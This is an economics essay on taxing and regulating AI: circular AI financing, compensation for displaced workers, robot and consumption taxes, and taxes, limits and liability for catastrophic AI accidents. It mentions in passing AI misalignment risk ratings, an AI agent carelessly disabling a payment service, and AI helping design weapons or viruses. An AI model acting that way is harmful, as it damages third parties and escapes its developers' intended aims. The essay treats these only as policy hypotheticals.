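The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warns that, in a severe crisis, heavily indebted investors could amplify price falls and pass losses to the banks that lend to them. The Bank, quoted by Morningstar, is also concerned that losses on shares could make global investors sell government bonds. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, but they soon regained part of it, and the Bank saw little effect on wider financial markets.

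"Circular" refers to deals in which, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that then buys its chips. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such deals make it hard to judge the real demand for AI. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the US Federal Reserve's latest stability report, notes that chipmakers also guarantee the resale value of chips that customers use as collateral. If demand for AI fell, a chipmaker might have to pay on those guarantees just as its sales were falling. The summary adds that hedge funds' borrowing is at its highest since records began in 2013.

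The appropriate remedy is to limit borrowing and require disclosure of guarantees and other hidden commitments (own analysis). The limit should leave room for losses. If the fund in the example had put in $40 million of its own money, a 5% fall would have left it with $35 million, or about 37% of its assets. That is well above the 20% its lenders require, so it would not have had to sell. But if regulators had made 40% a permanent minimum, the same fall would have forced a sale. Regulators therefore need to require more of investors' own money in good times and let investors draw on it when prices fall. A general tax on AI would be a poor substitute because it would also fall on companies that build data centres out of their own profits.

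## Remedies for people who lose only through prices

When a price change costs translators or bookkeepers income without making the economy less efficient, the reason to help them is fairness. A government can give them money and let firms use whichever method is cheapest, or it can tax or restrict the technology that replaced them. Economists usually recommend giving money, but their argument depends on what the tax system can do.

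### Why economists would leave production alone

In the first translation example, a $20 tax on each $30 AI-translated page raised the price back to $50 and returned the work to human translators. For a translator who could earn $40 doing other work in the time a page takes, the tax protects a rent of $10 a page.

The government could instead put a $20 tax on every translated page, whether a person or AI translates it. Publishers would then use AI, and buyers would still pay $50, of which the government would collect $20. It could give the translator $10 to replace the lost rent and have $10 left over, because AI uses $10 less of society's resources.

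Diamond and Mirrlees proved a general version of this result in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971). In their model, the government wants to redistribute income but cannot set a fixed sum for each person to pay or receive. It has to tax what people buy and sell, which changes how much they work and consume. Even so, if those taxes are set optimally, the economy should produce as much as it can from its resources, which economists call production efficiency. This implies that the government should not tax intermediate goods, which firms buy to make other things. Industrial robots and the AI that a publisher uses are examples.

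The proof has two important premises. The first is that firms make no profits, because they compete and doubling their inputs exactly doubles their output. A tax on an intermediate good must then raise final prices, so a tax on final goods could collect the same money without changing how firms produce. The second is that the government can tax every good and every kind of work at a separate rate. It could, for example, subsidise the pay of people with a translator's skills without subsidising anyone else who earns the same.

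*Generalized Production Efficiency* (Jacquet and Lehmann, 2025) finds that only the second premise is essential. Scandinavian countries tax income from work and income from capital separately, so they could accept a policy that raises output but shifts income from workers to investors, then adjust the two taxes so that nobody loses. They could not do this if the policy lowered some wages and raised others, because one tax schedule covers all wages. The paper warns that many countries' tax systems are not flexible enough for the theorem to apply.

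### Redistribution through the courts

A court could also redistribute income, for instance by making AI companies compensate the people they displace. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, argue that this is less efficient than using taxes. Someone who loses 30 cents of each extra dollar to income tax and 1 cent to a legal rule has the same incentive to work as someone who loses 31 cents to income tax, but the legal rule also distorts the activity it governs.

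In their main example, careless people cause accidents. If everyone pays full damages for the harm they cause, accidents and precautions cost each person $1,000 on average. Suppose courts instead charge rich defendants more and poor ones less, so that this cost ranges from $500 for someone with no income to $2,000 for someone earning $100,000. The rich then take too much care and the poor too little. The table compares this rule, combined with a 20% income tax, with full damages and a 21.5% tax.

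| | Damages depend on income, 20% tax | Full damages, 21.5% tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person with no income | Receives $2,000, bears $500 | Receives $2,500, bears $1,000 |
| Person earning $100,000 | Pays $18,000, bears $2,000 | Pays $19,000, bears $1,000 |
| Average tax revenue per person | $8,000 | $8,250 |

Everyone is as well off in the second case as in the first and has the same reason to work, but the government has an extra $250 per person to spend.

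Kaplow and Shavell assume that people notice how much of any extra income the legal system would take, and that legislators are willing to adjust the tax. They argue that even if legislators redistribute too little, courts could hardly move much more money without legislators noticing. Lawsuits are also a haphazard way to help the poor, because they reach only the few people who become parties to one.

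Their argument is about the overall distribution of income, and they explicitly exclude claims that a particular person deserves payment. The argument also fits displaced workers imperfectly (own analysis). An income tax treats a translator and a shop assistant who each earn $35,000 alike, even if only the translator used to earn $60,000. A public programme for people whose earnings have dropped could distinguish between them without penalising firms for using AI.

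### When a robot tax can help

Beraja and Zorzi, among others, propose taxing automation to correct an inefficiency. A government might also tax robots purely to redistribute income, if it cannot help the right workers in another way.

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, modeled an economy in which robots replace people in routine jobs and make people in non-routine jobs more productive. The government can see what people earn, but not which type of worker they are or how many hours they work.

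Suppose routine workers earn $20 an hour and non-routine workers earn $50. A routine worker makes $800 in a 40-hour week. If the government supports people who make $800, a non-routine worker can claim the support by working only 16 hours, which limits how generous it can be. Now suppose a tax on robots changes the two wages to $21 and $48. The routine worker makes $840, and the non-routine worker needs 17.5 hours to make the same. Cutting hours to claim the support is less attractive, so the government can offer more, but the tax also makes production less efficient.

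In the December 2020 version of the paper, the best tax on robots is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after, and then zero. Workers in the model choose an occupation when young and can never change it, so the tax helps older people who can no longer leave routine work. Promising generous support to routine workers would give young people a reason not to learn other skills. Rebelo and colleagues admit that the plan requires commitment, because a later government would be tempted to tax robots again to help whoever was in routine work by then.

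Unlike Bill Gates's argument for taxing robots, this one does not depend on replacing the tax revenue from lost jobs, because automation in the model raises both output and total tax revenue.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) look for the optimal robot tax without having to model how robots replace workers. They adjust the robot tax and the income tax together, keeping the distribution of well-being unchanged, until no further gain is possible. They mainly need to know how robots affect wages at each level of income. The result does not depend on how much the government values equality.

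Costinot and Werning used Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence on industrial robots in the United States to estimate a robot tax of 3.78% to 6.42%. Their 2018 version had estimated 1% to 3.7%. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), a news article from their university, MIT, gives that lower range for the published paper. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

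Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may fall as robots spread, even while inequality rises, but for a different reason than Rebelo and colleagues. Once an economy has many robots, each additional one has less effect on relative wages, so taxing it does less to reduce inequality. In the 2018 version, they add that concern for low-paid workers does not justify taxing innovation itself, as long as the government can tax the firms supplying the new technology.

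*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds that the best robot tax is zero in its main case. This contradicts Rebelo and colleagues' result less than it seems to (own analysis). The government in this model can tax skilled and unskilled wages at different rates and send money directly to unskilled workers, so it has less need to influence wages by taxing robots. The model also compares only long-run outcomes, and Rebelo and colleagues' tax would have ended by then too.

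All these estimates are for machines that widen the gap between low and high pay. If AI mainly replaced well-paid professionals and narrowed the gap, the same reasoning could favour a subsidy (own analysis).

### The economic loss rule

Tort law decides when people must pay for harm they cause outside a contract. Under its economic loss rule, courts usually deny damages for a purely financial loss, meaning one that does not result from harm to the claimant's own body or property.

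The legal scholar William Bishop defended the rule in 1982 by arguing that such losses are often transfers. Suppose a company carelessly lets its AI agent disable a payment service for a day. A shop that uses the service loses $10,000 in profit, but its customers go to a rival, which earns $10,000 more. If the company had to compensate the shop, it would be paying for a loss that society as a whole did not suffer. It might then spend more on preventing such failures than they cost society.

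The rule is only a rough guide to which losses are transfers. *The Plural -and Misleading- Notion of Economic Loss in Tort* (Gómez and Ruiz, 2002) compares two employees who each lose a month's wages through someone else's carelessness. The one who was injured can recover the wages, but the one who had no work because the accident destroyed the employer's building usually can't. Yet society may lose a month's work in both cases. The rule can also allow compensation for a transfer. The owner of a damaged shop can claim for lost sales even if rivals made those sales instead, although a tenant in the same shop usually can't.

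Gómez and Ruiz argue that "economic loss" lumps together cases with little in common, such as a badly drafted will and a blocked shop entrance. Courts also disagree on the rule. An Ohio court rejected a claim like the second employee's in 1946, but a Spanish court accepted one in 1986. In *Canadian National Railway v. Norsk Pacific Steamship*, Canada's Supreme Court awarded damages to a railway that used, but did not own, a bridge hit by a barge. The railway's loss was real because rerouting trains uses up fuel and time.

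Bishop's theory had early critics even as an explanation of the law. In *The Economic Loss Problem*, Rizzo (1982) called Bishop's article important but complained that it did not clearly separate what the law is from what it should be.

The rule makes no difference for most displaced workers (own analysis). A company that sells a cheaper translation service has usually done nothing careless or unlawful, so the translators it displaces would have no claim even without the rule.

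### How politics treats price changes

*Public Policy Toward Pecuniary Externalities* (Holcombe and Sobel, 2001) argues that markets need pecuniary externalities to work efficiently. It also argues that policymakers do not distinguish pecuniary externalities from technological ones and often try to prevent the pecuniary ones, which wastes resources. Buyers gained more from cheap AI translation than translators lost, but each translator loses far more than any one buyer gains, so translators have more reason to lobby (own analysis).

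The Sling's *A Progressive Platform for Confronting the AI Threat to Jobs* uses the reasoning that worries Holcombe and Sobel. The essay takes a textbook diagram of pollution, replaces the pollution with job losses, and concludes that AI companies should pay a special tax. It does not subtract what employers and customers gain when labour costs fall.

The warning against blocking price changes does not rule out compensating the people who lose from them. Compensation could make useful changes easier to accept, because workers who expect help may be less likely to demand a ban (own analysis).

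### Can a price change wrong someone?

Daniel Hausman's 1992 essay *When Jack and Jill Make a Deal* is about what justice requires when an agreement between two people affects others. Hausman is one of several philosophers who think that effects through prices can also be a moral concern. Richard Endörfer and Hayden Wilkinson each defended that view in 2022. According to *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, they share the modest conclusion that even if the state should not regulate price effects, people should at least be aware of how their buying and selling affects others. The article rejects both arguments and favors leaving price effects alone unless someone finds a better one.

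One argument for a moral claim is that a few translators may lose much of their income so that many customers can each save a little. Another is that the translators may have trained for years when nobody could have foreseen cheap AI translation. An argument against is that every price is good for someone and bad for someone else. If translators could demand compensation whenever the price fell, buyers could demand it whenever the price rose, and nobody could safely change what they buy or sell.

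People can also accept that society owes displaced workers support without believing that an AI company has wronged them (own analysis). Taxpayers in general would then bear the cost. If the company did wrong them, it should pay, even if a tax could move the same money more efficiently. Kaplow and Shavell's argument cannot settle who should pay, because they set aside claims based on what people deserve.

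### Wage insurance, basic income and public shares

Wage insurance pays part of the difference between a worker's old and new wages. If it covered half the gap, a worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would receive $10,000 a year. According to The Sling, *The Economist* called in May 2026 for a public scheme like Denmark's.

A major advantage of wage insurance is that payments depend on how much someone's earnings fell, so officials need to know what the person used to earn but not whether AI caused the loss (own analysis). Paying only those who find a new job also encourages people to look for one. But such a scheme does nothing for those who find no work, it may tempt people to accept lower pay than they could get, and freelancers' past earnings can be hard to verify.

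A basic income avoids these problems by paying everyone the same, but most of the money goes to people who have lost nothing. Paying $1,000 a month to 250 million adults would cost $3 trillion a year, and a translator who had lost $20,000 would get the same amount as a neighbour who had lost nothing. A basic income becomes more suitable if AI displaces so many people that identifying the losers no longer matters.

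The Sling objects that a basic income ignores the dignity of having a job and proposes a large federal jobs programme instead. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) cites earlier work by Korinek on an economy in which human labour has lost most of its value. In that economy, making support conditional on work is worthwhile only if work has benefits that people don't take into account when deciding whether to work.

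A public fund that owns shares in AI companies would pay most when those companies do well, which may also be when they displace the most people. Korinek and Lockwood describe such funds as insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop. The same applies to "universal basic capital", which gives people shares of their own, and to windfall clauses, in which companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits. How a government acquires the shares can affect investment (own analysis). Buying them at market price does not discourage it. Taking them once may not either, but it will if investors expect the government to do it again.

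### What to tax

Korinek and Lockwood ask how governments could raise money if AI does most work. They leave aside taxes meant to correct externalities. If wages fell from 60% to 20% of national income, a 30% tax on wages would raise 6% of national income instead of 18%. Their main replacement for the wage tax is a consumption tax, because people also pay it when they spend their wealth.

A constant consumption tax does not discourage saving. With a 25% sales tax, $125 buys $100 worth of goods today. If the $125 is saved for a year at 4% interest, it grows to $130 and buys $104 worth, so the reward for waiting is still 4%. A 25% tax on interest would cut that reward to 3%. A sales tax takes a larger share of income from people who spend everything they earn, but equal payments to everyone can reverse this. With a payment of $5,000, a household that buys $10,000 worth of goods gains $2,500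 overall, and one that buys $100,000 worth loses $20,000.

Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents heavily, including those from land and unique datasets, because such a tax does not discourage investment. One method is a cash-flow tax, which lets companies deduct investments immediately. Suppose the rate is 30% and a company invests $100 million. The deduction saves it $30 million in tax, so the investment costs it $70 million. If the project brings in $104 million, the company keeps $72.8 million, the same 4% return it would earn without the tax. If the project brings in $200 million, the government collects $60 million. Such a tax is difficult because the government must treat losses the same way as gains. A high profit may also be the reward for taking a risk that usually fails.

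Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, only when the user is a final consumer. A tax on a household's chatbot use is a kind of consumption tax, but a tax on a hospital's use of AI falls on an intermediate good, which Diamond and Mirrlees would leave untaxed. Taxes on robots and on compute, the computing power behind AI, also fall on inputs to production, so they discourage investment.

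Korinek and Lockwood would reserve those taxes for a more distant future in which AI systems accumulate resources that never reach human consumers, so that consumption taxes raise too little revenue. In a simple model, the best annual tax rate on such systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%.

Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects to using a compute tax to fund a basic income now, because the proposal depends on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change. Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had no input into the analysis in *Public finance in the age of AI*, according to the paper's Brookings Institution page.

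### Proposals in the United States

Three US senators had made proposals by July 2026, when *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* appeared. Bernie Sanders had introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares to start a public fund. Mark Kelly's policy plan included an AI Horizon Fund, which would use contributions from technology companies to pay for infrastructure, environmental repair and support for workers. Elizabeth Warren had called for a tax on AI, with attention to the energy that data centres use. OpenAI had also revived its chief executive Sam Altman's idea for an American Equity Fund, which would distribute gains from owning AI capital.

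Faivre and Cen note that tax bills have an advantage over most AI regulation in Congress. The Senate can pass them with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while opponents can block most other bills that lack a larger majority.

The proposals have different purposes (own analysis). Sanders's fund would share the gains from AI without requiring anyone to prove that AI had harmed them. Kelly's would both help people who lose through prices and repair direct environmental damage. A company's contribution would discourage that damage only if it depended on how much the company caused. Virginia has already approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The tax has the usual drawback of taxing an intermediate good if its purpose is to raise money for displaced workers. It makes more sense as a charge for pollution or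 grid costs that data centres do not otherwise pay.

The Sling would go further and require companies with rising profits to pay severance equal to a year's wages if they announce more than 1,000 layoffs and attribute them to AI on a call with investors. A company that dismissed 2,000 people earning $60,000 each would owe $120 million, but it would owe nothing if it gave investors a reason other than AI.

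## Catastrophic accidents: the cost developers do not bear

An AI system that helped someone release a deadly virus, or that shut down a country's power grid, would harm people directly, as smoke does. When translators lose income to cheap AI, their customers save that money, but when an accident kills someone, no one gains what the victim lost. Builders might earn $10 million replacing a hospital that an accident destroyed, but this doesn't offset the loss, because the same workers and materials could have built a second hospital instead.

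Some losses in a catastrophe would still be transfers. If an attack wrecked one port, shipping companies would pay higher fees at other ports, and the owners of those ports would gain what the shipping companies lost. An estimate of the damage should include the deaths and the wrecked port but not the higher fees (own analysis).

### Whose losses are external

Suppose a product would be worth $100 to a buyer if it were safe, but the buyer expects it to do them $30 of harm. The buyer will pay only $70, so the developer has an incentive to make it safer. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) point out in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that this incentive fails when customers overlook the danger, because they will still pay $100. They call such harm an "internality". It can justify warning or protecting customers, but it is not an externality, because the person harmed is a party to the sale.

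Bystanders and future people are not parties to the sale. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* counts both groups among those exposed to a catastrophe. It also counts the fear people live with and the money they spend on precautions, which are costs even if no catastrophe happens. Whether an extinction would also wrong people who would then never be born is an ethical question (own analysis).

Developers would also die in an extinction, so they bear part of the cost. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, an extra 0.1% chance of death costs an engineer $10,000, and a $20,000 bonus would more than make up for it. The same risk to all 340 million Americans costs $3.4 trillion (own calculation).

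### A training run with a $1 billion external cost

The external cost of a risky decision is

external cost = added probability × harm to others

Suppose that by training a new AI model, a company raises the chance of a certain accident from 1% to 1.1%, and that the accident would do $1 trillion of harm to third parties. The training adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, so its expected external cost is 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion. The original 1% is excluded because the training did not cause it. If a rival would soon have done the same training anyway, the added probability may be smaller.

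Now suppose $200 million of safety work would halve the added risk. The table shows what the company pays with and without a charge equal to the external cost (own calculation).

| | No safety work | With safety work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm to others | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Company's cost with no charge | $0 | $200 million |
| Company's cost with the charge | $1 billion | $700 million |

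Without the charge, the company would save $200 million by skipping work that is worth $500 million to other people. The charge leads the company to do the work. A flat fee of $1 billion on every training run would not have this effect, because the company would owe the same amount however careful it was.

The government therefore needs to know how much risk each run adds. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues that the effect of a particular decision at an AI company is much harder to see than a ton of carbon dioxide's contribution to climate change, which is fairly clear. Weil would therefore rely mainly on liability after an accident, although no company could pay $1 trillion in damages.

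### Do developers already have reason enough to be careful?

A catastrophe would probably ruin the company that caused it, so its owners have a strong reason to avoid one. But they can't lose more than they have. If the company in the example is worth $500 billion, the run's added risk costs its owners $500 million in expectation. They would spend up to that much to remove the risk, but no more, even though removing it is worth another $1 billion to everyone else (own calculation).

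The model of Guerreiro and colleagues shows when self-interest is enough. Each person who uses an AI product does a small amount of expected harm, e, to everybody, including the developer. There are N households, and using the product is worth v to each buyer after allowing for any danger to themselves. Release benefits society if

v ≥ (N + 1) × e

but an unregulated developer, who can charge each buyer v, releases the product whenever v ≥ e. In a town of 999 households and one developer, a product worth $50 to each buyer is worth releasing only if e is at most 5 cents. The developer would release it even if e were $49. The two agree when the harm is tiny, and also when it is so large that the developer's own share outweighs the profit. Self-interest may therefore stop a company from doing something almost certain to kill its own staff, while leaving it willing to take a 0.1% chance.

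### How uncertain the probability is

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the average was above 10%. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a study in which forecasters disagreed far more, with estimates at the 25th and 75th percentiles differing by a factor of about 100. With estimates that far apart, the charge on the training run could be $100 million or $10 billion. These estimates are also for AI as a whole, while a tax would have to be based on the share of the risk that one run adds (own analysis).

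The uncertainty remains even for a single company. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", but said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

A tax office would have to turn "low" into a number, and a tenfold error would make the charge ten times too high or too low. The number could also be out of date as soon as the company trains a more capable model (own analysis).

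Weil argues, against the objection that the risk is too speculative to price, that every policy to reduce it, including subsidies and safety rules, depends at least implicitly on an estimate of its size. So does a decision to do nothing, which makes sense only if the risk is small or nothing useful can be done about it (own analysis). The objection is stronger against a tax that rises with each small increase in risk than against funding research to measure the risk or requiring tests before release, because the tax requires the most precise estimates.

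### Why a tax fails when developers and regulators disagree

Guerreiro and colleagues find that making developers pay for whatever harm their AI actually does leads to the right decisions if developers and the government agree about the risk and developers can pay. But a developer who thinks the training run adds only 0.01 percentage points to the risk expects to pay $100 million, not $1 billion, and will go ahead with a run that earns $300 million.

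Charging developers in advance, based on the government's own estimate, solves part of this problem because they owe the money whatever they believe. It still fails when developers can test a product on some users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. An optimistic developer expects good results, so they overvalue the test and include too many people.

For example, suppose a test on a million users would certainly reveal how dangerous a product is, and a test on a fraction m of them would do so with probability √m. Each tester adds $100 more expected harm than benefit. A conclusive result is worth $100 million to society, because it shows whether to release the product. The expected net value of the test, in millions of dollars, is

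100√m − 100m

which is highest when m is 0.25, or 250,000 testers. An optimistic developer values a conclusive result at $140 million. The table shows how many testers each developer would choose under different policies (own calculation from a simplified version of the model).

| Policy | Developer who agrees with the regulator | Optimistic developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charge of $100 per tester | 250,000 | 490,000 |
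| Charge of $140 per tester | 128,000 | 250,000 |
| No charge, limit of 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |

No single charge suits both developers. The government could set a separate charge for each if it knew what they believed, but it couldn't find out by asking, because both would claim to be pessimistic to get the lower charge. The limit works for both even if the government doesn't know what they believe.

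Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether a product is safe enough to release at once. If it isn't, the developer may test it on a limited number of people. Based on the results, the regulator then either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. Britain's financial regulator has let companies test new products on limited groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have adopted similar schemes.

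Guerreiro and colleagues note that the rule has the same effect as a tax that takes all the revenue of any developer who exceeds the limit. The rule is better than an ordinary tax with the same rate for every user.

The model also assumes that developers can reverse an early release and that a withdrawn product does no further harm. These assumptions are reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a virus that someone used AI to design during that release. A rule about release also would not prevent an accident while the company was still training the AI system or using it internally. The regulator would have to step in earlier for such risks (own analysis).

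### Slowing down while learning

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the industries using it can't go back to the old technology. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one will ever come, so it makes sense to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add others later.

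In the paper's illustration, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology then cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20% chance falls to about 8% (own calculation). If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

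If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth also makes a disaster worse. Waiting sacrifices little by comparison, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. When the possible damage is small relative to an industry's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

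Companies adopt too quickly because they ignore part of the damage. The annual tax that corrects this in a given industry is

tax = μ × λ × η × D / (ρ − g)

where μ is the current probability that the technology has a disaster in store, λ is the yearly chance that such a disaster arrives, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. D is the yearly damage that the company would ignore. Dividing by ρ − g, the interest rate minus the technology's growth rate, gives the present value of damage that continues for ever and grows with the technology.

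With the numbers above, an interest rate of 4% and D at $1 billion, the tax is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 billion / 0.014, or about $357 million a year. If the technology grows by 3.8%, the denominator falls to 0.002 and the tax rises to $2.5 billion (own calculation). A small disagreement about long-run growth can therefore change the tax as much as a large disagreement about the probability of disaster.

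The right tax also differs between industries. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax might delay AI adoption by those companies, but it can't make them adopt it later than an industry with greater private risk and smaller public risk. If separate taxes are impractical, the government can keep the most dangerous industries from using the technology until the risk has fallen. Acemoglu and Lensman also list mass unemployment as possible damage, but the tax should not count the part of workers' losses that employers and customers gain (own analysis).

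The case for waiting depends on how people learn about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the danger becomes clear at the same speed however many industries use the technology. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that if people learn about harms by using AI, faster adoption is generally better because they find problems sooner. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar argument in an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, saying that the way to address the risks is to "ship product and learn". This argument is more convincing for harms that people can notice and undo than for an irreversible disaster (own analysis).

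### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A tax discourages risky decisions, but society can also pay to make AI safer. Jones asks how much that would be worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output.

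How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction in about ten years. No amount of money could remove more than half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

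Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in 33% of the simulations. Spending nothing is best when, approximately,

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of output. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3, and spending nothing would be best.

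These figures count only people alive today. If people also cared about a future population as large as the present one, the best level of spending in the main case would rise from 15.8% to 29.5%. The argument for spending a lot therefore holds even if future generations are given no weight, provided there is useful safety work to fund. Even 1% of US output would be about $290 billion a year (own calculation), and Jones does not identify projects that could use that much money and reduce the risk as assumed.

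Jones writes that AI companies' actions clearly have "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Such a tax would raise money but charge a careful company as much per chip as a reckless one (own analysis).

### When a limit works better than a price

Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* gave economists a general rule for choosing between a tax and a limit. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarise it, a regulator who is unsure of companies' costs should set a limit when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits. In that case, a small mistake in the tax would cause a large change in companies' behaviour, which would do a lot of damage.

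Suppose a company can scale up a model. Each unit of scale up to 100 causes $1 million of expected harm, but each unit after that causes $50 million, because the model becomes able to help design weapons. The company earns the same profit on every unit and has the equipment for 200. The regulator knows only that the profit is either $9 million or $11 million a unit. Either way, the best scale is 100, because profit exceeds expected harm on each unit up to that point and is less than expected harm on each unit after it (own calculation).

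| | Profit of $9 million a unit | Profit of $11 million a unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax of $10 million a unit | Company stops at 0, and society forgoes $800 million | Company goes to 200, and society loses $3.9 billion |
| Limit of 100 units | Company stops at 100 | Company stops at 100 |

A tax is better than a limit when the harm per unit is steady and companies' costs change steeply. For example, if each use of a chatbot adds the same small risk of fraud, a slightly too strict limit could block very valuable uses, while a tax would let those continue and discourage the rest.

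Koh and Sanguanmoo also argue for limits because regulators can't predict what a company will learn about its own technology. In their model, the policy with the best worst-case result is a fixed fee followed by a strict limit on development. Until it reaches the limit, the company pays nothing extra for going further, so the fee does not distort its response to bad news. Under a tax on each step of development, a company that grows a little more confident with every step without a disaster may carry on when a regulator with the same information would stop. The harm this can do in their model has no upper bound.

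In a later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) add learning that comes from the passage of time. The policy that does best in the worst case then limits how far a company can scale up in each period, and the regulator changes the limit as new evidence arrives. They also write that powerful AI has not yet caused significant harm, so the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight. They leave open what the limits should be and who should set them.

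A ban, which is a limit of zero, makes sense if even the first step would do more expected harm than good, or if a short wait would reveal a lot about an irreversible danger (own analysis). Any limit also has to apply to something a regulator can measure. A regulator can check how much computing power a company uses, but a limit on it would miss a dangerous model that needs less than the limit.

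## Liability and insurance for catastrophic accidents

A tax on risk or a limit on development requires the government to estimate the danger in advance. Liability leaves most of that estimating to the developer, who usually knows more about the system. In the earlier example, a training run adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $1 trillion accident, which imposes an expected cost of $1 billion on others. Spending $200 million on safety would halve the added risk, but liability gives the developer a reason to spend it only if the developer would really have to pay for the harm.

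### A company that can lose only $50 billion

A judgment-proof party cannot pay the full damages a court might award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they can lose no more than they have.

For an AI developer, the expected cost of a risky decision is roughly

expected payment = p × q × (the smaller of H and A)

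where p is the probability of an accident that the decision adds, q is the chance that the victims win in court, H is the harm, and A is what the company owns. If the company has $50 billion in assets and the victims are certain to win, it expects to pay 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million for the training run, not $1 billion. The safety work would save it only $25 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $200 million on it (own calculation).

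Shavell points out that such a company may take too little care, and may also do things it should not do at all. In one of his examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

The company is also unlikely to buy full insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 insured against the whole $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they could otherwise leave to the victims. For the training run, full insurance at a fair price would cost $1 billion and save the company only $50 million in expected damages.

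### Harm without a plaintiff or without proof

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to sue, no working courts, or survivors who could not prove their case. If the victims had an even chance of showing that the company's model contributed to an attack, the company's expected payment for the training run would fall from $50 million to $25 million.

Weil describes a case in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, OpenAI rushes in response, and OpenAI's next system causes an accident. Meta's decision contributed to the accident, but no court could trace the harm back to Meta and hold it liable. Weil also accepts that tort law cannot deal with political disinformation. Even when a disaster has a clear cause, the economic loss rule could prevent many businesses from claiming for lost income.

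### Negligence and strict liability

Shavell found that a negligence rule can make a judgment-proof party more careful than strict liability does, because reasonable care removes all of its liability under negligence but only makes an accident less likely under strict liability.

Suppose a $40 million precaution would halve the risk of the training run, and courts consider it part of reasonable care. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the company's expected payment from $50 million to $25 million, so the company doesn't take it. Under negligence, the precaution reduces the expected payment to zero, so the company takes it. Neither rule would lead the company to spend $200 million on safety work, because it can't save more than $50 million in expected payments (own calculation).

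Shavell's earlier article, *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, describes a different weakness of negligence. A party that takes due care owes nothing, so it ignores the harm that remains and may do too much of a dangerous activity. Suppose the training run would earn $300 million after all safety costs, would benefit nobody else, and would still impose $500 million of expected harm despite every reasonable precaution. The run shouldn't go ahead, but a careful company would do it anyway under negligence. Strict liability would deter the company if it could pay in full (own calculation).

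Weil adds that reasonable care usually means following established safety practices, and nobody has yet established practices that make very capable AI safe. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for better ones. It also spares courts from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. One objection is that strict liability would discourage useful innovation. Weil replies that governments can subsidise the benefits of AI directly instead of letting developers impose risks on others.

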